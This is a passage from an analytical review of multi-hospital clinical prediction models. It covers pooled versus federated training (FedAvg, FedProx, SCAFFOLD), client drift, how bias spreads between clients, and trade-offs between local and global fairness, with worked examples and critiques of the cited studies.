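The most detailed recent comparison on records is Burkhart and colleagues' August 2026 study of the University of Chicago, Northwestern and MIMIC-IV data. The researchers converted all three sets of records to a common format, then trained a *generative event model*. Much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text, this model learns to predict the next event in a patient's record from the preceding tests, drugs, vital signs and transfers. A separate logistic regression then uses the model's internal summary of a patient's first 24 hours to predict each of 12 later outcomes, including death, ventilation, dialysis, and dangerous blood pressure or potassium levels.

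They compared this model with ordinary logistic regression and with boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 12 outcomes and three sites.

| Model | Tested where trained | Tested at another site | Loss on transfer | Gain from pooling all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
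| Boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.002 |
| Event model, one pass over the data | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Event model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

The best event model lost about a third as much performance as boosted trees when moved to another site. This comparison may favor the event model, because Burkhart and colleagues appear to have fitted its final logistic regressions on records from the site being tested. The transferred event model would then have learned from local outcomes, unlike the transferred boosted trees.

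The advantage also varied by outcome. For death, boosted trees had a higher average AUROC than the event model at the site where each was trained (0.922 against 0.903), but a lower one at other sites (0.856 against 0.885).

Pooling made little difference. It raised the best model's score by 0.004 at the University of Chicago, 0.009 at Northwestern and 0.003 in Boston, all less than the margin of error of about 0.01. If a shortage of data had been the main problem, Chicago should have gained the most, because pooling multiplied its training data by more than five and Northwestern's by less than two. Even in a common format, the other hospitals' records were evidently not a substitute for local ones.

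The researchers also varied how much local data the event model had. When a hospital had few records, a model trained at the other two sites did better than one trained locally. Local models caught up after roughly 3,000 examples, though the exact point varied by site and measure. Models trained on all three sites generally stayed ahead of local ones, but the gap shrank as local data grew.

Burkhart and colleagues give no results by sex, race or age, although the model uses all three as inputs. This gap matters because more than half of the African American patients in the pool come from the University of Chicago. Pooling could have helped or harmed those patients without visibly changing the site's average.

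### Which hospitals gain from a pool

How much a hospital gains from outside data depends on how much data it already has. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. A hospital with almost no data should use the outside model as it is, one with some data should refit that model, and one with plenty gains nothing from outside data. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compares a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV, also finds outside data useful only when local data are scarce.

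That study also found that simple models transfer more reliably than complex ones. This seems to contradict Burkhart and colleagues, whose most complex model transferred best and whose logistic regression lost as much performance as boosted trees. But their logistic regression was hardly simple, with a yes-or-no input for each of 1,344 kinds of event, many of which would reflect local habits.

Training on data from a variety of hospitals helps most at hospitals that did not contribute data. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* (2023) reports that models trained on several groups of patients did significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same number of patients from one group. This is probably because mixing groups dilutes patterns peculiar to one hospital. The dilution also means that a hospital loses patterns that were useful to it.

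Pooling hurts performance most when the outcome itself depends on local decisions. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Versions trained on data from many institutions did very well on other multi-institution data but much worse at one hospital, where models trained on its own records did well. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on available beds and nurses and on local rules, so pooling averages policies that may not apply at any one hospital.

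How the records are represented also matters. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) pooled seven intensive care datasets that used different codes and languages. Models given each entry as text benefited more consistently from pooling than models given codes, which fits the earlier example of six hospitals with six sets of codes for one antibiotic.

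### Models trained on a software vendor's records

In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used Epic's far larger Cosmos collection to train event models called Comet on 118 million patients and 115 billion medical events. To predict an outcome, Comet generates many possible futures for a patient and counts how often the outcome occurs.

The researchers tested three sizes of model, from 62 million to 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 78 tasks. Larger models did better on nearly all tasks, and on most of them the largest model matched or beat models built for a single task. For readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best single-task model. It did worse than single-task models at predicting complications in patients treated for high cholesterol. For six newly arising diseases, it had the higher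 AUROC on only one, but it scored higher on all six by a measure that gives more weight to finding rare cases.

"Scale" here means bigger models and more training. Waxler and colleagues did not compare a model trained on 10 health systems with one trained on 300, so their results do not show what each extra hospital contributes. They also randomly assigned 90% of patients to training and 10% to testing, so the test patients came from the same health systems as the training patients. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would perform at a hospital outside Cosmos.

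Epic now calls the models Curiosity. Its announcement, *Comet: a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*, refers readers to the 2025 paper for early results. In *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026), the company describes future uses from managing chronic disease to running hospitals.

The 2025 paper reports only aggregate performance, not results by hospital, and Waxler and colleagues list performance and calibration within subpopulations as future work. The data for such a check exist, since a tenth of 118 million patients is almost 12 million. However, the tests of newly arising disease used only about 5,000 patients each, and fewer than 1.5% of them developed any given disease. If Asian patients are as common in that sample as in Cosmos, it would contain about 245 of them, with fewer than four cases of any given disease. A useful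 check would need far larger samples, which would take a lot of computation because the model generated 60 futures for each patient.

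## How does federated training carry hospital differences into the shared model?

Like pooled training, federated training favors hospitals with more records. The shared model can also differ from the one pooled training would produce, and nobody can examine all the records together. Tests on hospital records suggest that merging the hospitals' models reduces accuracy only slightly when researchers tune the method carefully, but there is much less evidence about fairness.

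### One round of FedAvg

A round of FedAvg has four steps, which Asad, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction*, set out for hospitals:

1. The server sends the current model, w, to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records. It takes a small batch of records and computes the gradient g, the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest. It then moves the model a small step the opposite way, w ← w − ηg, where η sets the size of the step. In the studies discussed here, hospitals go through all their records between one and five times per round.
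3. Each hospital sends its changed model back.
4. The server averages the models by number of records, w_new = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + … + (n_K/n) w_K.

The invented hospitals A, B and C hold 80%, 15% and 5% of the records, so their weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose that the model is a logistic regression with a coefficient for high lactate, and that the best value of this coefficient is 0.40 for A's patients, 0.60 for B's and 1.00 for C's. If each hospital trains until it reaches its own best value, the average is

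0.80 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.46

High lactate multiplies the odds of death by 2.7 at hospital C, but the shared model multiplies them by only 1.6. That is close to the correct value of 1.5 for hospital A, which has the most influence on the shared model because it has 80% of the patients. Averaging the three hospitals equally would give about 1.95, which is better for C but too high for A.

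Pooled training also pulls the model toward A, but FedAvg can strengthen that pull. Hospitals usually go through their records the same number of times, so A takes 16 times as many steps as C in each round and gets closer to its own best value. In the Boston simulation by Tertulino and colleagues, the Emergency Department took more than 1,500 steps per round, while the surgical intensive care unit, with 610 training stays, would have taken six.

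### Client drift

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) describes a further problem, *client drift*. When hospitals' records differ, training at each hospital moves the model toward what suits that hospital's patients. The server's average then moves toward the average of the best local models, which is generally not the best model for all the records together.

The lactate example shows why. If high lactate is rare at A and common at C, a record from C provides more information about the coefficient than a record from A. Suppose that it provides eight times as much, and a record from B twice as much. Pooled training takes this into account and settles at

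(0.80 × 1 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 2 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 8 × 1.00) / (0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 8) = 0.60

FedAvg gives 0.46 if every hospital trains to convergence in each round. More rounds do not help, because each hospital ends at the same value every time. If the server averages after every step, FedAvg reaches 0.60, the same value as pooled training. With a step size of 0.1, and with each hospital's error growing as the square of the distance from its best value, three steps per round lead to 0.53 and ten steps to 0.48. Drift favors the largest hospital here, but it would work against A if A's records carried the most information.

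Smaller or fewer steps reduce drift but require more rounds of communication. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the problem remains even if every client takes part in every round and uses all its records for every step. In the worst case, the error left after R rounds is at least proportional to G²/R², where G measures how much the clients' gradients differ.

### How FedProx and SCAFFOLD limit drift

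FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced, penalizes a hospital for moving far from the shared model. Instead of its own average error F_k(w), hospital k minimizes

F_k(w) + (μ/2) ‖w − w_t‖²

where w_t is the model the server sent out and μ sets the strength of the penalty. With μ = 0 this is FedAvg. In the example, if hospitals train to the end in each round, μ = 1 moves the result from 0.46 to 0.49 and μ = 10 moves it to 0.55. The penalty also slows training, since with μ = 10 each round covers only about an eighth of the remaining distance.

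FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow clients, which systems running FedAvg often drop. Dropping this work matters for site bias if the slow clients are small hospitals with weak computers, and *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) advises developers to check which clients a deadline excludes. Li and colleagues report that FedProx raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points in highly varied networks, but they used general test datasets, not hospital records.

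SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each step instead of limiting the distance. Every hospital keeps an estimate c_k of its own gradient, the server keeps the average c of these estimates, and each local step becomes

w ← w − η (g_k(w) − c_k + c)

At 0.60, the pooled answer in the example, A's gradient is 0.20, B's is 0 and C's is −3.20. Under FedAvg, A would start to lower the coefficient and C to raise it. The weighted gradients cancel, since 0.80 × 0.20 equals 0.05 × 3.20, so c is zero. Under SCAFFOLD, each hospital then subtracts its own gradient, and the model stays at 0.60. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SCAFFOLD reaches the pooled answer however much the clients differ. SCAFFOLD requires the hospitals and the server to exchange the estimates as well as the models.

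Neither method changes the hospitals' weights. At best they recover 0.60, while C's patients need 1.00.

### Seven methods, 49 hospitals and 12 care units

Tertulino and colleagues measured how much drift matters on real records. They trained the same small neural network with seven federated methods on the 49 eICU hospitals and again on the 12 Boston care units. Each run had 50 rounds of three passes over the records. They tuned every method on validation data, kept the model from its best round, and repeated everything with ten random splits of the patients.

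| Method | Change from FedAvg | AUROC, 49 hospitals | AUROC, 12 care units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAFFOLD | Corrects the direction of local steps | 0.819 | 0.886 |
| FedProx | Limits the distance of local training | 0.815 | 0.877 |
| FedAvg | None | 0.813 | 0.874 |
| FedAdagrad | Server adapts the size of its own step | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| FedAdam | Same, with a different rule | 0.810 | 0.876 |
| FedYogi | Same, with a different rule | 0.810 | 0.876 |
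| FedCluster | Drops clients with unusual updates | 0.812 | 0.867 |
| Pooled training | | 0.818 | 0.888 |

Across the 49 hospitals, the best federated method matched pooled training, and plain FedAvg came within 0.005 of it. The best federated method still matched pooled training when the researchers added vital signs and other first-day measurements, which raised SCAFFOLD's AUROC to 0.878. In an earlier comparison on 20 eICU hospitals, the best federated model scored 0.012 below the pooled one. However, that study evaluated the federated models after their last round and the pooled model at its best point in training, and it ran each method only once.

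SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg came partly from correcting client drift and partly from a simpler local training procedure with a tuned step size. When the researchers gave FedAvg the same procedure, SCAFFOLD still led by 0.004 across the hospitals and 0.008 across the care units, so client drift accounts for roughly that much of the gap. SCAFFOLD was also sensitive to its training settings. Its best step size in eICU was a hundred times the best one in Boston, and in Boston it collapsed within three rounds with the other methods' optimizer.

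The choice of method mattered more in Boston, where the Emergency Department held 78.7% of the stays. The best and worst methods differed by 0.019 there, compared with 0.009 across the hospitals. FedAvg peaked on validation data around the seventh round and then deteriorated, and using its last model instead of its best would have lowered its score by 0.084. The researchers attribute this to one dominant client. That is plausible, but death rates also varied more among the care units than among the hospitals. When the researchers split the Emergency Department at random into four clients, SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg fell only from 0.012 to 0.010. A large block of similar patients may therefore matter more than whether a single client holds them.

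Local fine-tuning made up for much of the drift. Each client trained the finished model for one more pass over its own records. Among the care units, this raised the AUROC by 0.010 to 0.024 for six of the methods and by 0.003 for SCAFFOLD, leaving all seven within 0.006 of one another. Among the hospitals, it added at most 0.002.

### Differences hidden by the average

SCAFFOLD's AUROC ranged from 0.772 to 0.871 across the 49 hospitals, but chance could account for most of this spread. The typical hospital had about 150 deaths, so its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. Even if the model worked equally well everywhere, the best and worst of 49 such hospitals would typically differ by 0.09 or 0.10.

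The gap between patients aged 65 or over and younger ones is better supported, since it is based on about 2,000 deaths in each test set. It was 0.051 under SCAFFOLD (0.788 for older patients against 0.839 for younger ones) and 0.052 under FedAvg, so correcting drift barely changed it. Tertulino and colleagues consider such a gap common when age is a strong predictor, presumably because age is less useful for ranking patients who are all old. Scores were similar for women (0.816) and men (0.822). Asian patients had the lowest score of any racial or ethnic group, 0.800, but only about 35 of them died in each test set.

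In Boston, SCAFFOLD raised the AUROC for Hispanic patients from 0.853 to 0.906, a much larger gain than the 0.012 for all patients. Drift may therefore harm small groups more than the overall score suggests, although this result depends on about 66 deaths. The study compared groups for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg but not for the pooled model, so it does not show whether federation itself widened any gap.

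### Seven hospitals that treat different patients

Rajendran, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Data heterogeneity in federated learning with Electronic Health Records*, examined what makes hospitals in a federation differ. They predicted acute kidney injury and sepsis from 354 variables at seven eICU hospitals, each with at least 500 beds. The hospitals' patients were similar in age and sex, but the share of Black patients ranged from 2% to 30%, and the sepsis rate from 2% to 20%. One hospital had 88% of its patients in mixed medical and surgical units, and another had 16%. Only 22 of 254 drugs were in use at all seven hospitals.

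The table shows the range of AUROCs across the seven hospitals for logistic regression predicting kidney injury from the first 24 hours of data.

| Training | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | 0.680 to 0.809 | 0.771 to 0.834 |
| Pooled | 0.672 to 0.742 | 0.731 to 0.800 |
| Federated | 0.742 to 0.834 | 0.833 to 0.862 |

A large federated lead over pooled training suggests that the pooled model was poorly trained, not that federation is better, because both methods aim at nearly the same average error and pooled training has direct access to all the records. Rajendran and colleagues observe that the federated models' coefficients were closer to zero, which makes a model simpler and usually helps it on new patients. A pooled model with a penalty on large coefficients might have gained as much. They also used fixed training settings, whereas Tertulino and colleagues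 tuned theirs and found that the two methods performed equally well. In Asad and colleagues' simulation, federated training was also more accurate than pooled training (85.0% against 83.3%), but the simulation divided 303 patients from one clinic into four invented hospitals. Those percentages match 51 and 50 correct predictions out of 60, so the difference may be a single patient.

Rajendran and colleagues also leave it unclear how much each hospital influenced the shared model. They describe an average weighted by number of records, but their formula weights all hospitals equally. In the kidney data, the largest hospital would have 25% of the influence with weighting by records and 14% with equal weighting.

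Their more useful finding is about which predictors the models relied on. Blood tests and vital signs, such as creatinine for kidney injury, mattered at nearly every hospital, while drugs and demographic facts tended to matter at only a few. The researchers conclude that the shared models, both pooled and federated, kept the common predictors and gave little weight to those that mattered at only a few hospitals. Averaging should have this effect, so a specialized hospital could lose some of its best local signals. The evidence is only suggestive, because part of it comes from a score that multiplies a predictor's importance by the share of hospitals where it was unimportant. That share is the same in the local and shared models' scores, so the two would correlate to some extent whatever the models had learned.

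### Can a few biased clients affect the rest?

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, tested whether bias spreads from one client to another. They used US census data, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients. Each client had 1,000 people for training and 2,000 for testing, so no client outweighed another. The models predicted high income, public health insurance and employment. They measured bias in each client as the larger of the gaps between women and men in true positive and false positive rates, then averaged it over the clients.

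| Task | Trained alone | Pooled | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Public health insurance | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

Federated training widened the gap for income but narrowed it for the other two tasks, where it did as well as pooling or slightly better. This may be because the clients' mixes of people differed more in the income data. Most of the widening for income also occurred in the pooled model. FedAvg widened the gap by a further 0.021, which is less than the pooled model's standard deviation between runs (0.030), so these figures are weak evidence that averaging itself adds bias.

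The experiments on how bias spreads between clients are more convincing. Chang and Shokri recalculated each round's average without one client and measured how the other clients' gaps changed. Including a client whose own model had a large gap widened the others' gaps, and including one whose model had a small gap narrowed them. Training at the least biased client reduced the shared model's gap, but the next round of averaging undid the reduction.

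The researchers traced the effect to the 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters that connect directly to the "sex" input. Biased clients enlarged these parameters, and averaging passed the increase on to all clients. Dividing the 104 parameters by ten cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.9%. This fix requires a model that takes sex as an input. A model without that input could encode the same bias in other variables, where it would be harder to trace.

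Chang and Shokri also report that federation made the most biased clients fairer and the least biased clients less fair. Some of this pattern comes from how they define the fairness gain, which is a client's fairness gap under its own model minus its gap under the shared model. A client whose own model has a large gap, even by chance, will tend to show a large gain.

Except for SCAFFOLD, the other federated methods gave nearly the same income gap as FedAvg, between 0.199 and 0.203. SCAFFOLD cut the gap to 0.099, but its accuracy was 69.5%, below the 73.8% that clients achieved by training alone. The researchers ran SCAFFOLD with FedAvg's step size. Results from Tertulino and colleagues suggest this is a poor choice, so SCAFFOLD's effect on fairness remains unclear.

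There is less evidence from medicine. Chang and Shokri repeated the test on skin images from four medical centers and found that the accuracy gap between the sexes was larger under FedAvg than under local training at all four. But FedAvg was also less accurate than local training at every center, and its results varied widely between runs, so the gaps may have widened because the model had not trained properly. *FairFML* (2024), which predicts the outcome of cardiac arrest, found that FedAvg was occasionally fairer than both pooled and local models, on some measures and for some clients. *FairFedMed* (2025) notes that relatively little research has yet examined demographic differences between institutions in medical federated learning.

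A client can also spread bias on purpose. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) had one client train for unfairness, which raised the measured bias by as much as 90% while the shared model's overall accuracy held steady. A hospital is unlikely to do this deliberately, but the result shows that a server that tracks only accuracy can miss a serious change in fairness. *Fairis* (2026) proposes a way of merging models that limits the influence of such clients.

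### Is bias harder to find when nobody sees all the records?

Federation removes the most direct way to find bias, which is to look at the data. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) and *AFed* (2025) both point out that the server may not access clients' records, so most corrections designed for pooled data cannot be applied. Each hospital can still check its own patients, but it will often have too few. Tertulino and colleagues' test sets included about 35 deaths among Asian patients across 49 hospitals, less than one per hospital. These checks can also miss a gap that appears only across all the hospitals, as *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) warns.

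Early studies of federated training rarely examined bias. In *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data*, Crowson, Moukheiber and colleagues (2022) found 13 studies up to October 2020 that had trained models across separate institutions, and only one of them explicitly explored whether its data or model might be biased.

Many checks need only counts from each hospital. If each hospital reports, for each group, how many patients died and how many of those deaths the model failed to predict, the server can add up the counts and get exactly the false negative rate it would have calculated from the records. With *secure aggregation*, a form of encryption that reveals only the total, the server doesn't need to see any single hospital's counts, which could expose individual patients when a group has only one or two deaths.

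Tertulino and colleagues point out that hospitals could recalibrate a shared model in a similar way, because the correction in the study has only two parameters. Ranking measures are harder to handle, because the one used in the study to choose the best training round requires the hospitals' predicted risks, or histograms of them, not just simple totals.

*Multi-scenario evaluation of federated learning for privacy-preserving malaria prediction* notes that attackers can sometimes reconstruct individual training records from the updates hospitals send, which is a good reason to encrypt them. But with secure aggregation, the server sees only the total and cannot tell which hospital is pushing the model toward a biased result, so the leave-one-out test that Chang and Shokri used would not be possible.

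Counts also show that a gap exists but not why. If hospitals code the same drug differently, for example, an analyst with pooled records could notice by listing the codes. In a federation, someone at each hospital would first have to suspect the problem, then list its codes and compare them with the other hospitals' codes.

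## Can one model be fair at every hospital and fair overall?

A model can treat two groups of patients equally inside every hospital and still miss far more cases in one group overall. The reverse can also happen. Meeting both aims usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and researchers have measured that loss almost entirely on non-hospital data.

### Two definitions and how they come apart

*Local* equalized odds requires equal error rates inside each hospital. For every hospital h and groups a and b,

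P(flagged | died, a, h) = P(flagged | died, b, h)

P(flagged | survived, a, h) = P(flagged | survived, b, h)

*Global* equalized odds compares the groups' true and false positive rates over all hospitals' patients together. No real model matches these rates exactly, so *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets one limit on the gap between groups overall and another at each hospital.

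A group's overall detection rate is the average of its rates at the separate hospitals, weighted by where its cases are:

P(flagged | died, a) = Σ P(h | died, a) × P(flagged | died, a, h), summed over hospitals

A model's overall results can differ between two groups because the model treats them differently within hospitals, or because the groups go to different hospitals. The table shows an invented example of each, with 1,000 true cases in each group.

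| Case | Group | Detected at hospital 1 | Detected at hospital 2 | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal hospitals | X | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 87% |
| | Y | 90 of 100 (90%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 63% |
| Opposite gaps | X | 450 of 500 (90%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 80% |
| | Y | 350 of 500 (70%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 80% |

In the example with unequal hospitals, the model has the same miss rate for both groups within each hospital, but overall it misses 37% of group Y's cases and 13% of group X's. This is plausible in the United States, where Black and White patients often use different hospitals. In the example with opposite gaps, the two groups have the same overall miss rate, but their rates differ by 20 percentage points at each hospital.

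Local fairness leads to global fairness if both groups' patients are spread over the hospitals in the same proportions, or if the model works equally well at every hospital, which *FairFedMed* calls "site fairness". Developers can't control which hospital patients choose, so in the unequal-hospitals case, closing the overall gap while keeping local fairness requires making the two hospitals' rates equal. Lowering the alarm threshold at hospital 2 would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms, which equalized odds also restricts. If hospital 2's patients are harder to classify, the only remaining option is to make the model worse at hospital 1. Cutting the detection rate there to 60% would miss 300 more cases, 270 of them in group X, and would help nobody at hospital 2.

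The alternative is to give up local fairness. To be fair overall if nothing else changed, the model would have to detect about 87% of group Y's cases at hospital 2, compared with 60% of group X's in the same wards.

### What Hamman and Dutta proved

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, worked out the general relationship for a different standard, *statistical parity*, under which a model flags the same share of each group whatever happens to the patients later. They measure unfairness by how much a prediction reveals about a person's group, in bits, and split it into parts:

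global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

The *unique* part is information about a person's group that is in the prediction but not in the site. The *redundant* part is information that is in both, and it is the largest part when groups use different sites and the model flags people at different rates across those sites. The *masked* part appears only when the prediction and the site are considered together, as when the gaps between groups run in opposite directions at different sites.

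In their first example, 90% of one bank's customers are women, 90% of a second bank's customers are men, and the model approves every loan at the second bank and none at the first. Local disparity is zero, but global disparity is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. In their second example, each bank has equal numbers of men and women, and the model approves only men at one bank and only women at the other. Local disparity is then 1 bit and global disparity is zero.

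The theorems hold because no part can be negative. Removing all local disparity eliminates the unique and masked parts but leaves the redundant part. Removing all global disparity leaves the masked part. The proofs apply to any model, including one adapted to each site, but they don't establish how large each part is in real hospitals.

Hamman and Dutta note that the same approach extends to equalized odds by comparing people with the same outcome. The choice of standard matters in medicine. If older patients die more often, a perfect model would flag them more often and fail statistical parity, but it would satisfy equalized odds at every hospital and overall. Under equalized odds, then, the conflict between local and global fairness comes from the model's errors.

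They also show how to calculate the highest accuracy that any federated method could reach within chosen limits on both disparities. The calculation uses only counts of people by group, site and outcome, so it doesn't reflect how well the predictors reveal the outcome. They suggest restricting it to error rates that a trained model can achieve. Without that restriction, the maximum for equalized odds would always be 100%, because a perfect model would meet both limits. They ran their experiments on synthetic data and on Adult, a US census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and used hospitals only as an illustration.

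### The price in accuracy

Duan and colleagues restricted the calculation to the combinations of error rates that a model can achieve for each group at each site. They proved that finding the most accurate combination within both fairness limits is a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are the true ones and that the decision rule may use a person's group and site. Because the exact region of achievable rates takes a lot of computation to find, they replaced it with a smaller, simpler one, so the accuracy losses they measured may exceed the true minimum.

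In practice, the sites train a model with FedAvg and send counts of its errors to the server, which calculates the target rates. To reach its targets, each site keeps the model's answer for some people and gives the rest, picked at random, a fixed answer that ignores their records. In an intensive care unit, chance would then decide whether some patients set off an alarm, which would be hard to defend to their families.

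The table gives results on two datasets. The first is used to predict who has public health insurance, with the 50 US states as sites and race as the group. The second covers four skin diagnoses, with sex as the group. Each gap is the difference between groups in the rate of correct detection, so 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

| Limits applied | Insurance: accuracy | Gap within sites | Gap overall | Skin: accuracy | Gap within sites | Gap overall |
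|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 0.103 | 0.062 | 75.4% | 0.421 | 0.198 |
| Overall only | 76.6% | 0.163 | 0.001 | 74.9% | 0.241 | 0.048 |
| Within sites only | 76.5% | 0.048 | 0.020 | 69.5% | 0.116 | 0.161 |
| Both | 76.4% | 0.041 | 0.001 | 69.4% | 0.113 | 0.056 |

Making the insurance model fair overall made it less fair within the average state. For the skin images, making the model fair overall lowered accuracy by half a point, while making it fair within sites lowered accuracy by about six. Part of that larger drop may come from fitting noise. Roughly 10,000 images divided among five sites, two sexes and four diagnoses leave about 250 per combination on average, and the reported gap is the largest among the four diagnoses, so chance inflates it.

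The skin images are the only medical data in the study, and their "sites" are five age bands, not hospitals. Duan and colleagues varied how unevenly women were spread across these sites. When women made up 40% of every site, tightening the overall fairness limit from 0.3 to 0.05 did not reduce accuracy once the model was fair within sites. When their share ranged from 10% to 90% across sites, the same tightening reduced accuracy by 2.5%. This agrees with Hamman and Dutta's theorem.

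For predictions of hospital deaths, a small loss of accuracy would also be weak reassurance. Most patients survive, so a model that never flags anyone is right about most of them, and it satisfies equalized odds perfectly, both within each hospital and across all of them.

### Adjusting the outputs for both aims

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoGoFair*, leave the trained model alone and change the point at which it raises a flag. They proved which rule is the most accurate under both limits, assuming that the true risks are known and that few people share exactly the same risk. For statistical parity, the rule amounts to a separate threshold for each group at each site:

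threshold = ½ + (G + L) / 2p

All sites together set G, which corrects the overall gap. Each site sets its own L, which corrects the gap at that site, and p is the share of all people who belong to a given group at that site. With no fairness limits, G and L are zero and the threshold is ½, because the method counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Doctors rarely weigh them equally, so a hospital would need a version that weighs the two errors differently.

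*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to more than two groups or outcomes. It also includes a version that works during training by changing how much each kind of error counts for each group at each site. Both papers test statistical parity on several datasets, with people divided artificially among two to five sites. The table shows runs with both limits applied.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Largest gap within a site | Gap overall |
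|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | LoGoFair | 83.8% → 82.1% | 0.192 → 0.049 | 0.176 → 0.020 |
| Brazilian school exam | LoGoFair | 72.7% → 71.1% | 0.203 → 0.028 | 0.195 → 0.015 |
| Income | FedFACT, after training | 84.5% → 82.7% | 0.231 → 0.027 | 0.177 → 0.013 |
| Reoffending | FedFACT, after training | 69.7% → 67.3% | 0.359 → 0.064 | 0.277 → 0.014 |
| Reoffending | FedFACT, during training | 69.7% → 61.2% | 0.359 → 0.073 | 0.277 → 0.041 |

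The remaining dataset in both papers contains celebrity photographs, so neither method is tested on clinical data here. The reductions are large, and the trade-offs are fairly small except in the last row. But every run in the table missed the target gap of 0.01 within sites, because thresholds fitted to one sample do not fit the next exactly. Hospitals would find the target harder to meet, because many see only a few deaths in each minority group, which would make a one-point limit meaningless in practice.

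Adjusting after training also beat adjusting during training, partly because only the first method uses each person's group when it makes a prediction. A hospital that adjusted after training would apply different alarm thresholds by sex or race, relying on race entries that are often wrong. In the US, it would also have to consider whether those thresholds risk discrimination under the Section 1557 rule.

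### Does each hospital need its own rule?

Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *pFedFair*, argue that a single rule for all sites needlessly loses accuracy, even when the same characteristics carry the same risk everywhere. They proved this for statistical parity within each site. The loss occurs because the most accurate way to equalize two groups is usually to change decisions for the smaller one, and which group is smaller varies by site.

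Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients, but 90% of patients are men at the first and 90% are women at the second. At both, the most accurate rule flags 30% of men and 10% of women. The first hospital can equalize the rates by flagging 30% of women, and the second by flagging 10% of men. Either change alters decisions for only 2% of that hospital's patients. A shared rule must flag men and women at the same rate at both hospitals, and any rate between 10% and 30% changes decisions for 10% of patients across the two.

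In one experiment with income data, Lei and colleagues made the majority sex at one of five sites different from the majority overall. A shared model trained for fairness had a disparity score of 0.104 at that site, compared with 0.058 to 0.073 at the other four. Their method, which lets each site adapt the shared model to its own fairness limit, cut the score at that site to 0.031 and raised accuracy from 81.9% to 84.7%. Their other datasets covered reoffending and photographs of faces.

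The proof does not carry over directly to equalized odds, because one rule can satisfy equalized odds at every hospital if each group's error rates are the same everywhere. If those rates differ between hospitals, there is again a reason to use separate rules. For example, if the gaps at hospitals 1 and 2 run in opposite directions, lowering the threshold for group Y at both would narrow the gap at hospital 1 but widen it at hospital 2. Hospitals can use separate rules with the same model, as in LoGoFair, which keeps one shared risk model and gives each site its own thresholds.

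### Which aim suits whom?

Individual hospitals have the strongest reason to care about local fairness. In *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths across a hospital system. They argue that fairness at each hospital matters because that is where staff use the model. If the model misses more deaths among women than men at one hospital, the opposite problem at another hospital does not make up for it. They also provide rare evidence from hospital records. At 11 eICU hospitals, cutting the largest racial gap in predicted long stays from 0.2 to 0.05 lowered accuracy at the worst-performing hospital only from 0.62 to 0.60.

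A regulator also has reason to look at the overall figures. If it checked hospitals one at a time, it would pass both unequal hospitals and miss that the model overlooks nearly three times as many cases in group Y overall. Treating the choice of hospital as neutral is also questionable when history, money and insurance influence it. But the model may do worse at hospital 2 because patients there are sicker and harder to diagnose, as seems to have happened with Epic's sepsis model. In that case, changing the model to close the gap could do harm. The overall gap also depends on which hospitals take part. A regulator would learn most from the detection and false alarm rates for each group at each hospital, along with the number of patients behind each rate.

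Duan and colleagues state that the law requires hospital networks to be fair both overall and in each hospital. They cite the Health Equity and Accountability Act of 2022, but Congress did not pass that bill, so the citation does not show that the law requires this.

Developers sometimes also want global fairness because, as *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* argues, it indicates how a model will behave at a hospital that joins later. This is true only if the new hospital resembles the existing hospitals combined. In the opposite-gaps case, the overall gap is zero, but a new hospital that resembled hospital 1 would have a gap of 20 points.

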